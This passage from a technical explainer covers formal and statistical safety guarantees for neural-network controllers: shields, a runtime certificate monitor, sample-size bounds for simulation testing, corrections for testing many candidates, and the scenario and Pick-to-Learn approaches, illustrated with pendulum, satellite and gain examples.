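A solver then finds an invariant for the pendulum under this program. The invariant contains every permitted starting state, where the angle is at most 20 degrees, and no state where the angle reaches 90 degrees. The network can take any action whose predicted next state lies in the invariant. Across a range of control problems, shielding typically added no more than a few per cent to the running time. The proof covers the program and the shielded network but not the network alone, so removing the shield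 would lose the guarantee even if the shield had rarely intervened.

A shield also depends on the system starting inside the invariant, the model predicting the next state correctly, and the sensor measuring the current state accurately. Zhu and colleagues replaced some terms in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations, so their proof applies to a slightly different pendulum. Sensor errors matter too. If the state in the example is 0.98 but the sensor reads 0.97, the shield predicts a next state of 0.9991 and lets the policy act, but the true next state is 1.019. To allow for sensor errors of 0.01, the shield would have to keep its predictions within 0.98, because the plant doubles the error.

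If the invariant is small, the shield will intervene often and the policy's advantages may disappear. If the search for a backup also runs out of time, there is no shield.

### Checking the certificate during operation

A certificate that is too large to verify everywhere may still be easy to check near the current state. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that does this while the system runs. It does not need access to the policy, only to the limits on its actions. At each step, the monitor works as follows:

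1. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, carry on.
3. Otherwise, find the edge of the certified set between the current state and an unsafe one, and check the certificate's conditions on the parts of that edge within reach.
4. If a condition fails, trigger a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

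Because the plant keeps moving during a check, each check must finish before the next sensor reading arrives, and its result must stay valid until the following check finishes. The monitor must therefore check two sampling intervals beyond the horizon it guarantees. With a reading every 0.1 seconds and a guaranteed horizon of 20 seconds, it must check 20.2 seconds ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. The simulation had six state variables, and they used barrier functions of four sizes. Where the last column gives two times, the first is for runs without a violation and the second for runs with one.

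| Hidden layers × neurons in each | Full verification in advance | Average check per step, looking 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | safe, 50 s | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | safe, 253 s | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 4.0 ms / 7.8 ms |
| 16 × 16 | unsafe, 6 s | 4.4 ms / 8.9 ms |

The monitor found violations in the barrier function that full verification could not settle in two hours. Out of 323 random starts, it reported violations in 5 with a horizon of 40 steps and in 164 with a horizon of 200, so a short horizon can miss most of the faults in a certificate. These faults may lie in places that the system never visits, so a warning does not mean that an accident was about to happen.

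In every experiment, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, far below the 100 milliseconds available. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which can't be established from an average. Checks take longest near the edge of the certified set, where the monitor may have to examine many pieces of the network and where a delay is most dangerous.

A warning also helps only if the fail-safe can still prevent the failure. If a car needs five seconds to stop, a monitor that looks two seconds ahead warns too late. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late when the system is close to leaving the certified set.

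## What statistical testing can still guarantee

If an exact verifier runs out of time, random simulations can still give a statistical upper bound on how often a policy fails. They need only a simulator and a way to draw scenarios at random, so they also work on plants that are too complicated for a proof. *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025) used them to design controllers for a model with 1,276 equations within a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

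### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all scenarios, and we draw N scenarios independently. The policy passes each one with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the risk of accepting such a policy at δ or below, we choose N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

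N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − ε) is negative. When ε and δ are both 1 per cent, the right side is 458.2, so 459 clean runs are enough.

This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. It grows slowly as the required confidence rises, so reducing δ to one in a million only raises N to 1,375. Reducing ε increases N much faster. With ε at 0.1 per cent and δ still at 1 per cent, N is 4,603.

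Good policies can fail this test too. A policy that fails in 0.5 per cent of scenarios is twice as good as required, but it passes 459 in a row only 10 per cent of the time. A longer test can allow some failures:

| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed for ε = δ = 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 459 |
| 1 | 662 |
| 2 | 838 |
| 3 | 1,001 |

The same policy passes the last of these tests 26 per cent of the time. In general, a test of N scenarios that allows k failures must satisfy

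Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j scenarios from N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is exactly ε. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, use the formula in the other direction. They count the failures in a test of fixed size and solve for the ε that the result supports.

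The tester has to fix N before the test. A tester who sees one failure in 459 scenarios, then draws 203 more and uses the second row of the table, gives the policy two chances to pass. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of scenarios would then pass 1.6 per cent of the time.

### Why the test needs new scenarios

The calculation assumes that the policy was final before anyone sampled the scenarios. The counterexamples on the training list break this assumption, because the learner has already adjusted the policy to pass them. The verifier also selected them because earlier candidates failed on them, so they are not a random sample.

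Such a test can be very misleading. For the plant x' = 2x + u, an extreme learner could memorise 459 starting states, apply u = −2x at those states and apply u = 0 everywhere else. This policy passes from all 459 states but fails from every other state with |x| > 0.5, and such states make up half of the interval.

The loop also needs a new set of scenarios for each candidate. If it reused the same 459 and added the failures to the training list, a later candidate might pass only because the learner had already trained on every difficult scenario in the set.

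### The endless run comes to an end

A statistical verifier would stop the run towards a gain of 1, which never ends with an exact verifier. Suppose starting states are uniformly distributed over [−1, 1], and each counterexample is again half as far from 1 as the one before. A random failing state halves this distance on average, because the failing states are spread evenly between the current boundary and 1.

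| Round | Candidate gain | Starting states that fail | Chance of passing 459 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 20% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.889 | 10% | below 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.947 | 5% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.974 | 2.5% | below 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.987 | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.994 | 0.63% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.31% | 24% |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.16% | 49% |

The failing share halves in every round, so the chance of passing approaches 100 per cent. The loop has about a 98 per cent chance of stopping within 11 rounds. The gain it accepts is still below 1, so the controller is unsafe from starting states near the ends of the interval.

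These tests simulate only one step, which is enough for an exact verifier but not for a test that tolerates a few failures. With a gain of 0.994, only 0.63 per cent of starting states leave in the first step, but the state grows by 0.63 per cent at every step, so 47 per cent leave within 100 steps. A statistical test therefore has to simulate the whole task, as SMC-ES does. With 100-step scenarios, only a gain of at least about 0.9999 would fail from 1 per cent of starting states or fewer.

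### Testing many candidates

The training loop tests a new candidate policy in every round, and each test may pass a bad policy by chance. If each test does so with probability at most δ, the probability that the loop accepts a bad policy within K rounds can be as high as about Kδ.

Suppose a motor allows gains only up to 0.989. Even the largest gain fails from 1.09 per cent of starting states, slightly more than the 1 per cent we tolerate, and it has a 0.66 per cent chance of passing all 459 tests. If the learner proposes this gain in every round, the loop has a 48 per cent chance of accepting it within 100 rounds. Without a limit on rounds, the loop is certain to accept it eventually.

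The example also shows that δ limits how often the procedure makes a mistake, not the probability that a policy is bad once it has passed. That probability is 1 here, because every policy this loop can return fails too often.

The danger is greatest when many candidates have failure rates only slightly above ε. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of scenarios has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing all 459 tests.

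The remedy is to make the tests stricter as the rounds go on. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that propose a set and receive either a confirmation or a counterexample. When nobody could confirm an answer exactly, she replaced the confirmation with random samples and increased their number in each round. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the number for round i as

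(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2), rounded up

This limits the risk in round i to δ/2ⁱ. The risks δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to at most δ, however long the loop runs. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) applied the same scheme to program verification.

Angluin's shares shrink quickly, so late rounds need many tests. Round k can instead get the share δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares also add up to δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all the terms except the first cancel.

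| Round | Same δ every time | δ/(k(k + 1)) | Angluin's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 528 | 530 |
| 5 | 459 | 797 | 808 |
| 10 | 459 | 926 | 1,154 |
| 20 | 459 | 1,060 | 1,847 |
| 100 | 459 | 1,376 | 7,392 |

A budget simplifies the correction. If the loop runs for at most 20 rounds, each round can use δ/20, which requires 757 clean scenarios per round.

Most of the extra draws come in the last round, because only a candidate that passes needs the full number. A zero-failure test can stop at the first failure, so rejecting the gain of 0.75 takes only five draws on average.

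### Whether SMC-ES reaches its stated confidence

SMC-ES tests every candidate with ε and δ both set to 1 per cent. Curcio and colleagues prove their guarantee by applying the result for a single test to the returned policy. This proof has a gap, because the returned policy is the first to pass among several candidates tested. If each test had an error probability of 1 per cent, the argument would support only 90 per cent confidence after ten rounds.

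The tests in the experiments were stricter, because each policy had to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row instead of 459. A policy that fails in more than 1 per cent of scenarios has a probability below 0.0044 per cent of passing 1,000 in a row. If every round used a test this long, the total risk of accepting such a policy would stay below 1 per cent for up to 231 rounds.

The larger number may include a correction for repeated testing. Curcio and colleagues take their test from Esposito and colleagues and restate its guarantee without saying how many scenarios the test draws. Picchiami, who co-wrote the earlier work, describes the guarantee in *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems* as covering the whole design algorithm, not just a single test. The 99 per cent confidence is therefore probably justified in the experiments, although the proof for SMC-ES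 does not establish it.

### Guarantees from the training scenarios

A simulator can produce new test scenarios given some computing time, but recordings from a real machine are harder to replace. If an engineer has wind measurements from 1,000 flights and sets half aside for testing, only 500 flights are left for training.

The scenario approach draws N scenarios at random before training, finds the best policy that works in all of them, and uses the same scenarios for the guarantee. In the gain example, suppose "best" means the smallest gain. Only the starting state furthest from 0 matters, because a gain that works there also works for all the others. If this state is 0.997, the gain fails only from states beyond ±0.997.

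The gain fails from more than a share ε of starts only if all N draws lie within 1 − ε of 0, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for a fresh test. With 459 training scenarios, the engineer can therefore be 99 per cent confident, without testing the gain, that it fails from at most 1 per cent of starts.

*On Repetitive Scenario Design* points out that the failure rate of such a solution is itself random, because it depends on which scenarios were drawn. The guarantee therefore needs two numbers, ε to limit the failure rate and δ to limit the probability that an unlucky draw pushes the failure rate above ε.

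For convex problems with d adjustable numbers, at most d scenarios determine the solution, and the others act as a test. A simple sufficient number of scenarios is

N ≥ 2 × (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

This formula is cautious. For the single gain it requires 1,122 scenarios instead of 459. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, it requires about 201,000.

Training a whole neural network is not a convex problem, so Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, first train a neural certificate by ordinary means and then optimise only its last layer, which is a linear problem. On a random process with five state variables, this took 31 seconds with a million sampled states. The certificate's conditions fail on at most 0.0056 per cent of the sampled region, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance (δ) that this bound is wrong. The paper's other method, which proves the conditions everywhere,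 took almost 32 hours on a different computer.

The faster result is weaker because the system might pass through the small part of the region where the conditions fail. A test of complete simulated runs avoids this problem because it measures how often the controlled system itself fails.

Boetius and colleagues describe the counterexample loop as a series of scenario problems, since each round solves for a finite list of counterexamples. But a verifier chooses these counterexamples, so the guarantee for randomly drawn scenarios does not apply.

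### Counting the scenarios that mattered

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the scenario approach to nonconvex problems. Their guarantee depends on how many of the scenarios would have been enough to produce the same solution, a number known only after training.

A short argument shows why a small number helps. Suppose that k of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce the policy. The other N − k then act as a fresh test of it, and a bad policy passes them all with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k scenarios, so the probability that any choice gives a bad policy that passes is at most

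C(N, k) × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Since k could be any number from 0 to N − 1, we allow each value a risk of δ/N and solve for ε.

Ordinary training of a neural network uses every scenario, so k equals N and the guarantee is empty. Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, keeps k small by running a counterexample loop on a fixed pool of scenarios:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training list.
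2. Test the policy on every scenario in the pool that is not on the list.
3. If all of them pass, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the worst failure to the list, train on the list and go back to step 2.

This loop always stops if each training call ends, because every round removes one scenario from the pool. It works with any learner, and the guarantee holds even if the final policy fails scenarios on its own list.

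The guarantee relies on a property called preference. If the method selects a certain list from a pool, it must select the same list after someone removes any of the unselected scenarios. Pick-to-Learn has this property, because scenarios that it never selects do not affect the training. This allows a much better bound, in which ε solves

C(N, k) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ / Σ C(m, k) (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = δ/N, summed over m from k to N − 1

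The difference is large for a pool of 1,000 scenarios and δ of 1 per cent:

| Scenarios on the list | ε from the short argument | ε with preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 19.6% | 7.8% |

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, September 2026) proves that preference alone is not enough to improve the bounds in the second column. It constructs methods with this property for which the bound is wrong with probability arbitrarily close to δ. A better guarantee would need further assumptions about the learner or the problem.

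In the gain example, Pick-to-Learn would start with a gain of 0 and move the starting state furthest from 0 to its list. The smallest gain that works there also works for the rest of the pool, so the loop stops with one scenario on the list, which gives a bound of 0.9 per cent. The special argument for this plant gives a tighter bound of 0.46 per cent with the same 1,000 scenarios, because it relies on one scenario always being enough.

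### When the budget ends training early

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes the original version of Pick-to-Learn as having to continue until no failures remain among the unused scenarios. Paccagnan and colleagues also give a guarantee for a run that stops after a fixed number of rounds. For that guarantee, k is the number of scenarios on the list plus the number of unused scenarios that still fail.

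Suppose the budget allows ten rounds with a pool of 1,000 scenarios. The list then holds ten scenarios, and the final policy fails in 40 of the other 990. Adding the ten listed scenarios to the 40 failures gives 50, so with 99 per cent confidence the policy fails in at most 7.8 per cent of all scenarios. Stopping at the budget therefore still gives a usable guarantee, even though the loop never found a policy that passed every scenario.

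This calculation requires the engineer to fix the number of rounds in advance. But a time limit may stop the run at any round, and the engineer may prefer an earlier candidate to the last one. To cover every possible choice, the engineer can divide δ by 1,000, the maximum number of rounds. This raises the bound in the example slightly, from 7.8 to about 9.3 per cent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

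An ε of 1 per cent allows one failure in every hundred runs. If 500 robots each carry out one task a day, the guarantee permits an average of five failures a day. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is at most one in a million would take about 4.6 million simulations without a failure.

The guarantee also does not limit how severe a failure can be. The test counts slight and disastrous violations equally, and the tolerated 1 per cent may include the most serious failures. Curcio and colleagues write that their policy guarantees that the simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. Their test supports only a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, where a failure is a fall or a reward below the promised minimum.

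These bounds hold for any distribution of scenarios, even if the engineer does not know it, but the scenarios in use must follow the same distribution as those in the test. A gain of 0.994 fails from 0.63 per cent of uniformly distributed starts. If the real plant always starts between 0.99 and 1, the same gain fails 62.5 per cent of the time.

An engineer can sometimes limit this effect. If no set of scenarios is more than c times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real failure rate is at most cε. With c = 2, a 1 per cent bound in the simulator becomes a 2 per cent bound in reality. In the example c is 200, because the simulator draws a start between 0.99 and 1 only 0.5 per cent of the time. The same 1 per cent bound would become 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

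The simulator may also compute the wrong next state, for instance because it underestimates friction. Running more simulations does not correct this error. Curcio and colleagues included random noise of about 1 per cent in half of their tasks, but the guarantee covers only the kind of noise they simulated. They leave tests on physical robots to future work.
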